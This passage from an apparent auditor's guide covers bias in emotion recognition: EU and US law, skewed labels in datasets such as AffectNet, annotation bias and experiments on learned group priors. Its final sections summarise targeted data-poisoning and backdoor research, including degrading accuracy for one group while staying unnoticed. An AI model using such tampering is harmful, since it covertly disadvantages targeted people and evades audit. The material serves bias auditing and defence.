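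Breaking the ban can bring a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The report also calls supervision highly fragmented. As of December 2026, no regulator appears to have published a decision enforcing the ban, and activity so far has been advisory. In July 2025 the Dutch authority examined emotion recognition in customer service, smartwatches and language models. According to Privacy-Web's *AP*, the authority found that it is not always clear how the systems recognise emotions or whether the results are reliable, and that people do not always know when the systems are in use. In September 2026 it also co-organised an event on the rules, Open Universiteit's *Emotion Recognition Systems under the AI Act*.

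### Duties for the uses that remain

Outside workplaces and education, the Act permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk in Annex III. The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must manage risks, examine the training data for bias, keep technical documentation, design for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it works.

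The Act lists polygraphs and similar tools for law enforcement and migration authorities as high-risk, so a new iBorderCtrl could be lawful. Critics noticed this before the Act passed. Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition?* describes an opinion piece whose anonymous author claimed to be an EU civil servant and named iBorderCtrl as a project that might benefit. Their criticism is fair, because the people with the least power to refuse, such as detainees and asylum seekers, get weaker protection than office workers. The Act does separately prohibit using only profiling or a personality assessment to predict that a person will commit a crime, which would cover some of what the engineer described in Xinjiang.

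These high-risk duties are not yet in force, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the delays as 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III and 12 months for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The duties for most emotion recognition systems, originally due in August 2026, therefore begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices, on 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not postpone the workplace ban.

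A provider can also avoid the high-risk duties under Article 6(3) by documenting why a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must still register the system in an EU database, using a form the Omnibus shortened, and national authorities can ask for the assessment. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, which in EU law means using personal data automatically to evaluate things about them, such as their behaviour or reliability. Most systems that attach an emotion to an identifiable person will do that, so an auditor reviewing an Article 6(3) assessment should read the part on profiling first.

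Article 50(3) requires deployers to tell people that an emotion recognition system is operating on them, as *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* summarises. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, despite the delay elsewhere. Systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime are exempt, so a traveller might never learn that a police system had scored her face.

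The Omnibus also made bias audits easier. Measuring errors by ethnicity requires data on ethnicity, which EU law treats as sensitive, like data on health, religion and sexual orientation. Previously, the AI Act let only providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to find and correct bias. But bias can also come from what deployers do and from systems that are not high-risk, according to Recital 9 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A new Article 4a therefore extends the permission to deployers and to other AI systems and models. Under the same recital, providers should be able to use the permission while they prepare for the high-risk rules.

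The permission is exceptional, and the strict conditions of the old rule still apply. The auditor must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Access must be restricted, nobody may pass the data to outsiders, and the auditor must delete the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. Sex and age are not on the sensitive list, so comparing errors for men and women requires only an ordinary legal basis under the GDPR, not this permission. A vendor who says that privacy law prevents any testing by ethnicity now has a weak argument in the EU.

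Better accuracy would not remove every reason for the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work and in education. Recital 44 cites the systems' limited reliability and lack of specificity, the same weaknesses that psychologists have found in facial expressions as signs of emotion, but it also cites their intrusiveness and the imbalance of power in those settings. The Future of Privacy Forum considers that imbalance the main reason for the ban, while Universiteit Leiden attributes the Act's restrictions largely to the unreliability of today's systems. Prégent worries that the case for regulation might seem to disappear if the systems became reliable. That worry applies more to the high-risk rules, which an accurate system with equal error rates could satisfy even if it were used to watch only one district.

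### Data protection and discrimination law

The GDPR applies whenever an operator processes personal data, so it also covers the text systems that the AI Act's definition leaves out. The operator needs a legal basis, must tell people what it does with their data, and must assess the impact in advance if the risk is high. Budapest Bank had relied on its legitimate interests, a basis that requires weighing those interests against the interests of the people affected. The Hungarian authority required a separate weighing for employees, because their subordinate position makes them vulnerable.

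An emotion reading may also count as sensitive data, but this is less certain. The GDPR gives biometric data extra protection only when an operator uses them to identify someone uniquely, and a camera that labels a passing face "angry" may not do that. The Hungarian authority treated the bank's voice data as ordinary personal data. The AI Act's definition of biometric data has no identification test, so the same recording can be biometric under one law and not under the other. The Commission accepts this result for the ban, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that, under recital 14, the Act's definition should be read in the light of the GDPR's. An auditor should therefore record the classification under each law separately.

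EU law prohibits indirect discrimination, which is a neutral-looking practice that puts people of a particular ethnic origin or sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the operator can show that the practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. In employment, the prohibition also covers disability, age, religion and sexual orientation. A claimant does not have to prove intent, so a skewed group prior can be unlawful whether it arose by accident or someone injected it, and a recruiter cannot defend it by blaming the vendor's model. Evidence of deliberate injection would still matter, because it could turn the case into one of direct discrimination, which is much harder to justify.

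### The United States

The United States has no federal statute on emotion recognition, but several general laws apply to particular uses. *George Orwell's Dystopian World is Coming to Life*, in the Harvard Kennedy School Student Policy Review, overstates the gap when it says that nothing in US law prevents companies from collecting people's emotions as data and using that data against them.

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and EPIC based its complaint about HireVue on that authority. HireVue dropped facial analysis before the agency took any public action on it. In a 2023 policy statement on biometric information, the FTC warned companies against unsubstantiated claims about the accuracy, reliability or fairness of biometric technology. A vendor that sells a "hostility detector" without evidence therefore risks FTC action as well as scientific criticism.

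Federal employment law can also apply to emotion scores. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits hiring practices that disproportionately exclude people by race or sex, unless the employer can show that the practices are job-related and necessary. The Americans with Disabilities Act could protect an applicant whose facial paralysis lowers her score. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on disproportionate effects alone. The order did not repeal the statutes, and applicants can still sue.

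State and city rules are more specific, though few mention emotion:

- Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires written consent before a company collects a scan of someone's face geometry or a voiceprint, and lets individuals sue. It covers an emotion recognition system only if the system makes such a scan.
- Illinois also requires employers who use AI to analyse video interviews to notify applicants, explain how the AI works and obtain their consent.
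- Maryland requires an applicant's consent before an employer uses facial recognition to create a template of their face during an interview.
- New York City requires an annual independent bias audit, with results by sex and by race or ethnicity, for automated tools that substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions.
- Colorado and California protect neural data, which matters for headsets that infer mood from brain activity. ISMS.online's *A Feeling of Foreboding* suggests that existing consumer privacy laws in some states might reach other emotion-reading wearables.

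An American employer may therefore be able to lawfully do something that would bring a European employer a heavy fine, as long as it gives the right notices and its tool does not produce a discriminatory result. However, the AI Act applies to any provider that puts a system on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters (Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

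### Deciding whether the audit goes on

The auditor classifies each use separately, because one product may serve several. As of December 2026 the results are:

- Prohibited: in the EU, inferring the emotions of workers, job applicants, pupils or students from their face, voice, body or typing, without a genuine medical or safety reason. The auditor reports this and stops, since equal error rates would not make the use lawful.
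- Permitted with duties: in the EU, emotion recognition on customers, patients, travellers or suspects. The operator must satisfy the GDPR and discrimination law now, inform people unless the crime exception applies, and meet the high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 (or 2 August 2028 for regulated products). Systems within the medical and safety exceptions also belong here, as do American hiring tools subject to state or city rules.
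- Unregulated by any law specific to emotion recognition: text-only systems in the EU, bare smile or frown detectors that nobody uses to infer emotion, and most American uses outside hiring. General privacy, consumer and discrimination laws may still apply. Where they do not, the auditor has no statute to cite and has to put the likely harm to the people watched directly to the client.

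## Inspecting the training data and labels

If the intended use is lawful, the auditor next examines the labelled training data. A link between a group and an emotion often shows up there before anyone trains a model, and finding it takes little more than counting. Explaining it is harder, because the auditor needs to know who labelled the data and where the developer got it.

### Counting labels by group

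The basic tool is a table with a row for each emotion label, a column for each group and the number of examples in each cell. Developers often cannot fill in the group columns from their own records. *Representational bias in expression and annotation of emotions in audiovisual databases* (Saakyan, Hakobyan and Drimalla, 2021) reviewed 130 emotion datasets of faces, voices or both, published between 1996 and 2020, and counted how many gave information about the people involved.

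| Characteristic | Datasets reporting it for the people shown or recorded | Datasets reporting it for the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 94 | 18 |
| Age | 49 | 9 |
| Ethnicity or race | 53 | 13 |

Some of the demographic information was vague, such as an age range without the number of older people. Among the datasets that gave figures for ethnicity, only eight included Black and Latinx or Hispanic people, always as a minority.

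AffectNet does not record its subjects' gender, so *Less can be more* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues, 2024) used FairFace, a classifier that guesses gender, age and race from a face. FairFace assigned an apparent gender to each of the 282,853 training images with one of seven basic labels. Its reported accuracy for gender is 92% to 98%, so the counts are good enough to show a pattern, but an auditor who uses the guessed groups to measure error rates has to allow for wrong guesses.

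| Label | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 6,962 | 17,803 | 28.1% |
| Disgust | 1,733 | 2,054 | 45.8% |
| Fear | 3,117 | 3,222 | 49.2% |
| Happy | 79,797 | 54,241 | 59.5% |
| Neutral | 33,708 | 40,858 | 45.2% |
| Sad | 11,175 | 14,156 | 44.1% |
| Surprise | 6,439 | 7,588 | 45.9% |
| All images | 142,931 | 139,922 | 50.5% |

The totals are balanced, but men outnumber women by more than two to one among the angry faces. Of the men's images, 12.7% are labeled "angry", against 4.9% of the women's. A model that learned only how often each label occurs with each gender would give "angry" a probability 2.6 times as high for a man as for a woman, and a real model can learn part of this association.

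Cramér's V condenses the table into one number between 0 (the labels are unrelated to the groups) and 1 (the strongest possible link). The calculation starts from the count that each cell would have if gender and label were unrelated. Women make up 50.5% of all images, so they should account for about 12,514 of the 24,765 angry ones. The actual count is 6,962. Squaring the difference and dividing by the expected count gives about 2,463 for that cell, and adding up all 14 cells gives a total known as chi-squared (χ²). Then

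V = √[ (χ² / n) / min(G − 1, L − 1) ]

where n is the number of images, G the number of groups and L the number of labels. For AffectNet χ² is about 10,740. Dividing by 282,853 gives 0.038, the smaller of G − 1 and L − 1 is 1, and the square root is 0.19.

Chi-squared alone is a poor guide because, with this many images, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. Cramér's V removes the effect of dataset size, but large classes dominate it, so it can miss a strong skew in a small class. For example, AffectNet has only 3,787 images labelled "disgust". If 90% of them showed men, V would rise only from 0.19 to 0.22, but a model would have fewer than 400 images of disgusted women to learn from. Auditors should therefore always check the contingency table as well as V.

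There are many alternatives to V, but *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2023) tried a wide range of measures on 20 facial expression datasets and found many of them redundant. The group totals, V and the shares within each label cover most of what an auditor needs. Laboratory datasets usually do well on V because researchers photograph every subject showing every emotion, but the expressions are posed.

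### Who saw anger in whose face

Emotion labels that are skewed between groups can have two causes. The images may differ, for example because a web search returned more scowling men than scowling women. Or the images may be comparable, but the annotators may have judged men and women differently, which is annotation bias. More balanced collection would fix only the first problem.

Social psychologists have studied the second possibility mostly with race. Hugenberg and Bodenhausen (2003), in *Facing Prejudice*, showed European American participants films of Black and White faces changing from angry to neutral or from neutral to angry, and asked them to detect when the anger disappeared or appeared. Participants with more implicit prejudice, which psychologists infer from timed association tests instead of direct questions, saw anger more readily in the Black faces. This was not true of similar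 White faces, and the prejudice that participants openly admitted to did not predict their judgments.

Later work supports this. *Priors and prejudice*, a review, describes studies in which people were more likely to misperceive anger in Black faces than in White ones. It treats group stereotypes as prior knowledge that shapes perception, much like a model's group priors. NC State's *Future teachers more likely to view black children as angry* (2020) describes the same error among people training to be teachers. The more prejudiced of them were also more likely to give White children the benefit of the doubt. The effect is not limited to White Americans. *Implicit Racial Attitudes Influence Perceived Emotional Intensity on Other-Race Faces* describes an experiment in which Chinese participants rated the intensity of emotion in Chinese and White faces, and their implicit attitudes influenced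 their ratings of the White faces.

These experiments are directly relevant to datasets such as AffectNet, in which a single annotator labelled each image. Taking a majority vote among several annotators removes one person's quirks, but not a prejudice that most of them share.

A follow-up experiment, *Ambiguity in social categorization* (Hugenberg and Bodenhausen, 2004), used faces whose race was hard to tell. According to the summary in *Look black in anger* (Hutchings, 2008), participants high in implicit prejudice were more likely than others to judge such a face to be Black when it looked angry, but not when it looked happy. So a face's emotion can influence its group label, as well as the reverse. If the same annotators label both group and emotion, they can create an association between "Black" and "angry" that the images do not contain. Using self-reported race avoids this, as does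 having someone assign apparent race from a different, neutral photograph of the same person.

### Comparing labels with muscle movements

To separate the two causes, an auditor needs a description of each expression that does not depend on the emotion label. In *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (2021), Chen and Joo used the Facial Action Coding System, which defines happiness as raised cheeks with narrowed eyes, combined with pulled-up lip corners. They tested for annotation bias by checking whether men and women who make the same movements are equally likely to be labeled "happy".

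Chen and Joo detected the movements with software called OpenFace. They first compared its output with expert coding of 24,600 images and found that its accuracy did not differ significantly between men and women. They then applied it to two laboratory datasets, KDEF and CFD, and three collected from the web. The table gives the share of faces labelled "happy" among those that showed both movements.

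| Dataset | Source | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF | Laboratory | 83.8% | 77.1% |
| CFD | Laboratory | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| ExpW | Web | 80.1% | 87.0% |
| RAF-DB | Web | 80.8% | 90.5% |
| AffectNet | Web | 77.8% | 86.0% |

All three web datasets favour women by 7 to 10 percentage points, but men in them are more likely than women to be labelled angry when their faces make the same movements. AffectNet therefore seems to have both a skewed set of images and annotators who added to the skew.

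Neither laboratory dataset shows a significant gap for happiness or anger. Chen and Joo suggest this is because experts vet laboratory images carefully, whereas laypeople label the web images. That may be right, but the laboratory sets are small (980 and 1,207 images), and some sizeable gaps in them could be due to chance. In CFD, for example, 49% of the women and 38% of the men who raised only their lip corners were labelled "happy", but this difference was not statistically significant.

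AffectNet also has about 540,000 images that researchers labelled automatically, using a model trained on the human labels. The gap between women and men persisted in these images: among faces with neither of the two movements, the model labelled 23.6% of women and 15.1% of men "happy", compared with 12.5% and 8.6% in the human labels. A vendor's statement that no person labelled the images therefore does not rule out annotation bias.

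Chen and Joo also tested whether these labels affect a model's predictions. They trained one classifier on the original ExpW labels and another on a version in which they had randomly switched some labels until men and women with the same facial movements were equally likely to be labelled "happy". In the test set, 36.3% of the faces of each gender were happy. The first classifier called 39.2% of the women and 33.4% of the men happy, while the second called 36.6% of the women and 36.0% of the men happy.

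The method is limited because OpenFace makes mistakes, and these may go in different directions for two groups even when it is equally accurate for both. Chen and Joo found no evidence of systematic annotation bias across racial groups, but they report that test for the label "happy" and for datasets made up mostly of White faces. The psychological experiments that seem to contradict this result concern anger, so an auditor worried about anger labels on Black faces still has to run the test.

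### Relabelling a random sample

Muscle coding is impractical for text and of limited use for voices, and many auditors lack trained coders. A cheaper check is to draw a random sample, hide the original labels and have new annotators, including members of the group concerned, label it again. The auditor then compares how often the new labels differ from the old ones in each group.

In an invented example, an auditor samples 200 images of Black men and 200 of White men, all labelled "angry", and asks a new panel to relabel them. The panel agrees with the original label for 170 of the White men but only 130 of the Black men. A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance, and it suggests that the original annotators saw anger more readily in Black men, although the new panel might instead be missing real anger in them. Using two panels, one from the group pictured and one from outside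 it, helps to distinguish these explanations. If both panels overturn the same labels, the original annotators were probably at fault. If only the in-group panel does, outsiders share the original reading, and a trained coder can examine the facial movements. Researchers have used in-group readers in the same way for posts written in a dialect.

The right annotator panel also depends on what the vendor claims the system detects. A system meant to predict how the average observer will see a face is accurate when it reproduces that observer's prejudice, which is a good reason to be suspicious of such a claim when the system is used in a security queue.

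The sample must include faces labelled "neutral" and "sad" as well as "angry", because if an annotator misses anger in White women's faces, those images will not be among the ones labelled "angry". To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one in AffectNet (77.8% against 86.0%) at the 5% significance level, an auditor needs roughly 360 smiling faces of each gender. If several suppliers labelled the data, the auditor should keep their batches separate, since labels that differ by supplier can indicate tampering.

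### Comparing datasets by their scores

Many developers start from a public dataset, and a published bias ranking would save an auditor work. *Faces of Fairness* (Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor, 2025) ranks four web datasets. It calculates seven indices for age, gender and race and averages them into a score from 0 to 100, where higher means more biased. The last column of the table comes from one of those indices and gives the average difference, across the seven emotion labels, between the share of men's images and the share of women's images with that label.

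| Dataset | Overall score | Average gap between men's and women's labels (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | 30.4 | 2.7 |
| RAF-DB | 30.1 | 3.1 |
| ExpW | 29.5 | 6.0 |
| Fer2013 | 27.9 | 3.6 |

AffectNet has the worst overall score but the smallest gender gap because several of the indices measure how unevenly the labels are spread within each group. A dataset in which 90% of the men and 90% of the women are labeled happy would score badly on them, although it links no emotion to either gender. That unevenness can still make a model worse at recognizing rare emotions.

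Two other indices are supposed to measure how well a person's group predicts the label, but their reported values are hard to believe. One, the Conditional-Entropy Bias Index, is about 90% for race in every dataset, which by its published formula would mean that race almost determines the emotion label. But by the researchers' own counts, 43% of the White faces in the pooled data are labeled happy, 26% are labeled neutral and the rest are spread over five other labels. Applying the formula to the AffectNet table above gives about 5% for gender, whereas the reported figure is 62.5%. The two tallies used different software to guess gender, but that cannot explain so large a gap. Leaving out the two indices makes RAF-DB the worst dataset, with Fer2013 still the best. It also weakens the conclusion that race is the most biased attribute, which rests largely on them.

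In a further test, Hosseini and colleagues trained a model on three datasets and tested it on the fourth, reasoning that a model trained on biased data would do worse on unfamiliar images. This gave a different ranking, with RAF-DB and Fer2013 as the more biased sources and AffectNet and ExpW as the less biased. The researchers acknowledge that some datasets contain faces that are harder to classify, which affects the result. Because the rankings are so unstable, an auditor is better off making the table for the dataset being audited.

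Their comparison of seven models is more informative, because all seven learned from the same pooled data. For each model, they found the emotion with the largest gap between groups on each of four fairness criteria, then averaged the results over age, gender and race. ViT, a vision transformer, had the worst score at 19.0, followed by CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, at 16.7. ResNet, an older convolutional network, had the best at 14.6. The other four fell between 15.3 and 15.6, too close to rank. POSTER, a specialist expression model, was the most accurate of the seven but scored worse for bias than ResNet, so accuracy is not a reliable guide to fairness here.

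One criterion, the ratio of missed cases to false alarms, has much larger gaps than the others and so strongly affects the average. Without it, CLIP replaces ViT as the most biased model, while ResNet and the similar XceptionNet remain the least biased. The finding that these two are less biased is therefore fairly robust, at least for training on these datasets, and it shows that the training data do not fully determine a model's bias. But a classifier called DeepFace guessed the group labels, and Hosseini and colleagues warn that its errors may be systematic, particularly for race.

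### Web-scale data and generated faces

To audit a system built on a general model, the auditor would need that model's training data, which most companies do not publish. The best available substitute is LAION-5B, an open collection of billions of captioned web images that developers have used to train many image generators. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (*Unmasking LAION-5B*, 2026) drew about a million links from it, could still download 464,161 images, and found 79,902 faces large enough to analyse. They used two classifiers to estimate each person's gender, age and race, and a third, Emo-AffectNet, to estimate emotion.

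Ducher's Z measures the association between one group and one label, while Cramér's V measures association across the whole table. Z is 0 when the group and label occur together as often as expected by chance, 1 when the group is as over-represented as possible, and −1 when it is as under-represented as possible. By this measure, men were over-represented among angry faces (0.42) and women among happy ones (0.19). People under 30 were under-represented in anger and disgust. Associations with race were slight and depended on which classifier was used to predict race.

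The 95% interval for men and anger, 0.40 to 0.43, accounts for sampling error but not for errors by Emo-AffectNet, which agrees with AffectNet's own test labels only 66% of the time and learned from existing emotion datasets. The same formula applied to the AffectNet table gives 0.44 for men and anger and 0.18 for women and happiness, close to the LAION values. The web as a whole may have the same skew as AffectNet, the classifier may have learned the skew from its training data and reproduced it on LAION's faces, or both. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues recommend checking their results against human labels, and until someone does, the finding is only suggestive.

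Developers who are short of examples may also generate faces artificially, especially for rare labels such as "disgust". In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) asked eight image generators, four Western and four Chinese, for photorealistic portraits of a happy, sad, angry, surprised, disgusted or fearful person, or of a person with no emotion specified. They kept 1,000 faces per generator for each of the seven requests, 56,000 in all, and used FairFace to estimate age, gender and race.

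Adding an emotion word to the prompt changed the apparent demographics of the generated faces. Without one, 80% of the faces seemed to be between 20 and 39 and 7.5% between 40 and 59. With "angry", the shares became 40% and 54%. With "disgusted", the share of White faces rose from 49% to 81%, and that of Asian faces fell from 26% to 2%. Anger, disgust, fear and sadness all shifted the results towards men. Human stereotypes differ more between these emotions, and people tend to associate sadness and fear with women, so the generators do not merely copy human prejudice. Chinese and Western generators showed similar patterns, and prompting the Chinese ones in Chinese did not remove them.

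A developer who added 10,000 generated "disgusted" faces to a dataset could therefore expect only about 200 of them to look Asian. The label would have more images, but its racial skew would get worse. The developer can control the proportions by naming the age, gender and race in each prompt. This doesn't make the emotion labels more reliable, because the label on a generated face is usually just the word in the prompt. Wei and colleagues did not test whether people would recognise the intended emotion, and for "fearful" several generators produced people hiding their faces behind their hands. An auditor should tabulate generated images separately from photographs and include a sample of them in the blind relabelling.

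## How a skewed association in training changes a model's answers

After finding a skew in the training data, an auditor needs to know how much it changes the system's output. In AffectNet, 4.9% of images of women are labeled "angry", compared with 12.7% of images of men. A model can learn this difference as a group prior.

### The arithmetic of a group prior

The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 4.9% corresponds to odds of 0.049/0.951, or 0.051, and 12.7% corresponds to 0.146. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining a prior with evidence, is then a single multiplication:

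posterior odds = prior odds × strength of the evidence

The posterior odds, meaning the odds after considering the face, are the prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. That strength is how common the expression is among angry faces, divided by how common it is among all other faces. Suppose a half-scowl is ten times as common among angry faces as among others. For a woman, the odds become 0.051 × 10 = 0.51, a probability of 34%. For a man, they become 1.46, a probability of 59%. A system that labels a face "angry" when the probability is above 50% will therefore apply the label only to the man.

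| Strength of the evidence for anger | Probability for a woman | Probability for a man |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 (none) | 5% | 13% |
| 3 to 1 | 13% | 30% |
| 10 to 1 | 34% | 59% |
| 30 to 1 | 61% | 81% |
| 100 to 1 | 84% | 94% |

The man's odds are about 2.8 times the woman's in every row, but this changes the label only when the evidence is ambiguous. The model labels a woman "angry" once the evidence passes about 20 to 1, and a man once it passes about 7 to 1.

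An invented example shows how a learned association between men and anger can change error rates. Suppose 60% of angry faces look clearly angry, 30% look ambiguous, and the rest look calm. Among faces that are not angry, 0.6% look clearly angry and 3% look ambiguous, so a clearly angry look favors anger by 100 to 1 and an ambiguous look by 10 to 1. The system labels women angry only when they look clearly angry, which gives a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.6%. It also labels men angry when they look ambiguous, which gives a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 3.6%. It therefore wrongly flags 60 of every 10,000 women who are not angry, compared with 360 of every 10,000 such men.

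These calculations assume that the model has fully learned both priors, but experiments suggest that real models learn them only partly. They also assume that the same expression is equally strong evidence of an emotion in men and women. That may be false for AffectNet, whose annotators were more likely to label a man angry than a woman who made the same facial movements. A model that has seen few angry women may also be worse at recognising their anger, which would make an angry expression weaker evidence of anger in women.

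If men in some setting are angry more often than women, a model that uses this difference can make fewer errors overall. Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, accept that such estimates could be justified if men and women express emotion differently, and say they have no data to settle the matter. But AffectNet's counts come from search results and single annotators, so they are poor evidence of how often people are angry in an airport queue. If 4.9% of both men and women in the queue are angry, a man with the half-scowl has a 34% chance of being angry, but the system reports 59%. About two in three of the men it flags on that evidence would be calm.

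### Experiments that skewed the data on purpose

Researchers can test how much of a skew a model learns by training it on data with a known skew. *Gender Stereotyping Impact in Facial Expression Recognition* did this with FER+, a collection of small greyscale web images. The researchers balanced men and women under every label, then removed some or all of one gender's images from a single label, either "angry" or "happy", while keeping the proportions of the seven labels fixed. They trained a small network from scratch ten times on each version. The table gives the average recall for angry faces in three of those versions, each with about 9,475 images.

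| "Angry" images in the training data | Recall for angry men | Recall for angry women | Gap (women minus men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men only | 81.3% | 51.9% | −29.4 points |
| Half men, half women | 76.3% | 73.2% | −3.1 points |
| Women only | 55.9% | 76.0% | +20.2 points |

Recall changed most for the group missing from the training data. When the researchers removed angry women, recall for women fell by 21 points, while recall for men rose by 5. The effect was smaller for happy faces, where the gap between women and men was 11 points when happy women were removed and 15 points when happy men were removed.

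These results also show that the network only partly learned the prior. With no angry women in the training data, a woman's prior odds of anger are zero, so under the formula she would never be labelled angry, whatever her expression. The network still recognised 52% of the angry women, presumably because men's and women's angry faces have much in common.

In 2024 Dominguez-Catena and colleagues ran a much larger version of the experiment on AffectNet. They built 88 training sets of about 117,000 images each and trained a bigger network, pretrained on general photographs, three times on each set. Across 11 of the sets, they varied the share of women in the whole dataset from 0% to 100%. In each of the other 77, they varied the share of women under only one label and kept the other six balanced.

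Removing one gender from the training data had a surprisingly small effect. Averaged over the seven emotions, recall for women was 6 points lower than for men when the model trained without women, and 7 points higher when it trained without men. Anger was the exception, with recall 24 points lower for women when the model trained without them. Skewing only the "angry" label had a much larger effect. The gap ranged from 44 points against women when all the angry training faces were men's to 47 points in women's favour when all were women's.

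Two of these training sets, each with 6,962 angry men and no angry women, help to explain why. The gap was 24 points when the set contained no women at all, and 44 points when it contained 55,204 women under the other six labels. The model was worse at recognising women's anger when it was also trained on thousands of women who were not angry. A model trained without women cannot learn a separate prior for them, so it has to treat them much as it treats men. If women appear under every label except "angry", looking like a woman becomes evidence against anger. The contrast is sharper for men. Training without any men barely reduced recall for angry men, while removing men from only the "angry" label produced the 47-point gap.

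If a dataset has too few women, adding thousands of images of smiling women would improve the overall balance. But it would also lower the share of women's images labelled "angry", which could make the model worse at recognising women's anger.

Skewing the "neutral" label produced the largest gaps, at 69 points against women when all the neutral faces were men's and 76 points in their favour when all were women's. A system that misses a neutral face assigns an emotion to a person who showed none, which is a serious error in a security queue. Skewing "neutral" or "happy" also moved recall for other emotions by up to 20 points. Both studies measured recall, so they do not directly show how often the models labelled calm people "angry".

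### Whether a small skew is safe

The two studies found different effects from small skews. In FER+, the gap stayed near its balanced level until the researchers had removed more than about 20% of one gender's angry images, or 40% of its happy ones. They suggested there might be a safe range for small skews. In AffectNet, even small skews seemed to affect the model.

They attribute this to the amount of data, since the AffectNet training sets were about 12 times as large as the FER+ ones, and a network that sees more examples can pick up a weaker association. That is plausible, but the studies also differed in the network, the pretraining, the image quality and the number of runs. It may also be harder for a network to distinguish men from women in a 48-by-48-pixel greyscale image, and it cannot learn a group prior for groups it cannot tell apart.

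Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers spaced their tests. Removing 20% of the women's angry images from a balanced label leaves women at 44% of it, so the range that the FER+ results suggested was safe for anger runs from about 44% to 56% women. The AffectNet study changed the share in steps of 10 points, so its mildest skews, 40% and 60%, were both outside that range. The results conflict more directly for happiness, where the FER+ range runs from about 38% to 62% and includes both of those skews.

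The FER+ range is also imprecise. Even with balanced data, the gap for anger was 3 points with a standard deviation of almost 5 points across the ten runs, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. I would not let a vendor rely on the range. This imprecision matters little for anger, because the public datasets are well outside the range. Women make up 36% of the angry faces in FER+ and 28% of those in AffectNet. If the AffectNet gap changed linearly between the two extremes, a share of 28% would mean a gap of about 18 points against women. In the experiments, the effect grew faster near the extremes, so the real figure is probably smaller.

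In 2025 Dominguez-Catena and colleagues extended the method to race, with five apparent groups. Again, skew under particular emotion labels carried over to the models more strongly than overall imbalance did, and the effect was stronger when several emotions were skewed at once. Skewed data also made the models less accurate, which counts against the common assumption that making a model fairer must make it less accurate. The researchers warn that their measures of model bias may be less sensitive to the effects of overall under-representation, so the lower figures for it don't prove it is harmless. They also had to leave out Indian and Southeast Asian faces because AffectNet has too few of them.

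All three studies come from the same research group and use the same software to guess apparent gender. The evidence that skew within a label matters more than overall balance comes from AffectNet and one kind of network, because the FER+ experiment skewed only single labels. A replication by another group would be useful, particularly on voices and text.

### Who could inject a prior

In these experiments, researchers deliberately gave models a group prior. Several people who handle a commercial system could do the same, and any of them could cause a similar result by mistake.

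| Person | What they control | How a similar skew arises by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller | Which expressions count as "angry" for each group | Labellers share a prejudice |
| Data supplier | Which people appear under each label | Search engines return more scowling men |
| Supplier of pretrained weights | What the model has learned before the developer trains it | The supplier's web data were skewed |
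| Writer of a language model's instructions | What the model reads about the people it will assess | A well-meant description of the customers contains a stereotype |
| Operator | The score at which the system acts | Staff tune the threshold on one group and use it for everyone |

Chen and Joo's experiment with adjusted "happy" labels is direct evidence that labels alone can carry a group prior.

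Pretrained weights are harder to check because the developer usually receives them without their training data. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) showed in *You Are the Trigger* that someone who tampers with a speech model during training can make it respond differently to one particular person's ordinary voice.

An operator can produce the same skew without changing the model. Suppose a model starts from odds of 0.051 for everyone, whatever their group. If the operator acts on scores above 50% for women and above 26% for men, the system will flag exactly the same people as the skewed model in the worked example. A lower threshold at one railway station has a similar effect if most of its passengers belong to one minority. An auditor who tests the model with a single threshold will find equal error rates and miss the problem, so the audit has to cover the settings in use at each site. Different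 thresholds are not suspicious in themselves, because developers also use them to close gaps between groups.

### What poisoning experiments have achieved

Someone who wants to harm one group by tampering with the training data would also want the model to keep working for everyone else, so that nobody investigates. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) tested whether this is possible by corrupting part of the training data for several ordinary classification tasks.

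When the task was to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. When the task was to classify gender from photographs of faces, accuracy fell from 100% to 60% for Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60, and by about 15 points for white people aged 30 to 45. The round figures of 100% and 60% suggest that the test set contained few Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

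In the experiment closest to emotion recognition, a language model classified film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers targeted clusters of similar reviews rather than groups of people. In the worst case, accuracy on the targeted cluster fell by about 51 points, while accuracy on other reviews fell by at most 1 point. Across their other tasks, the average loss outside the target was larger, but still only about 3 points or less in the main comparison.

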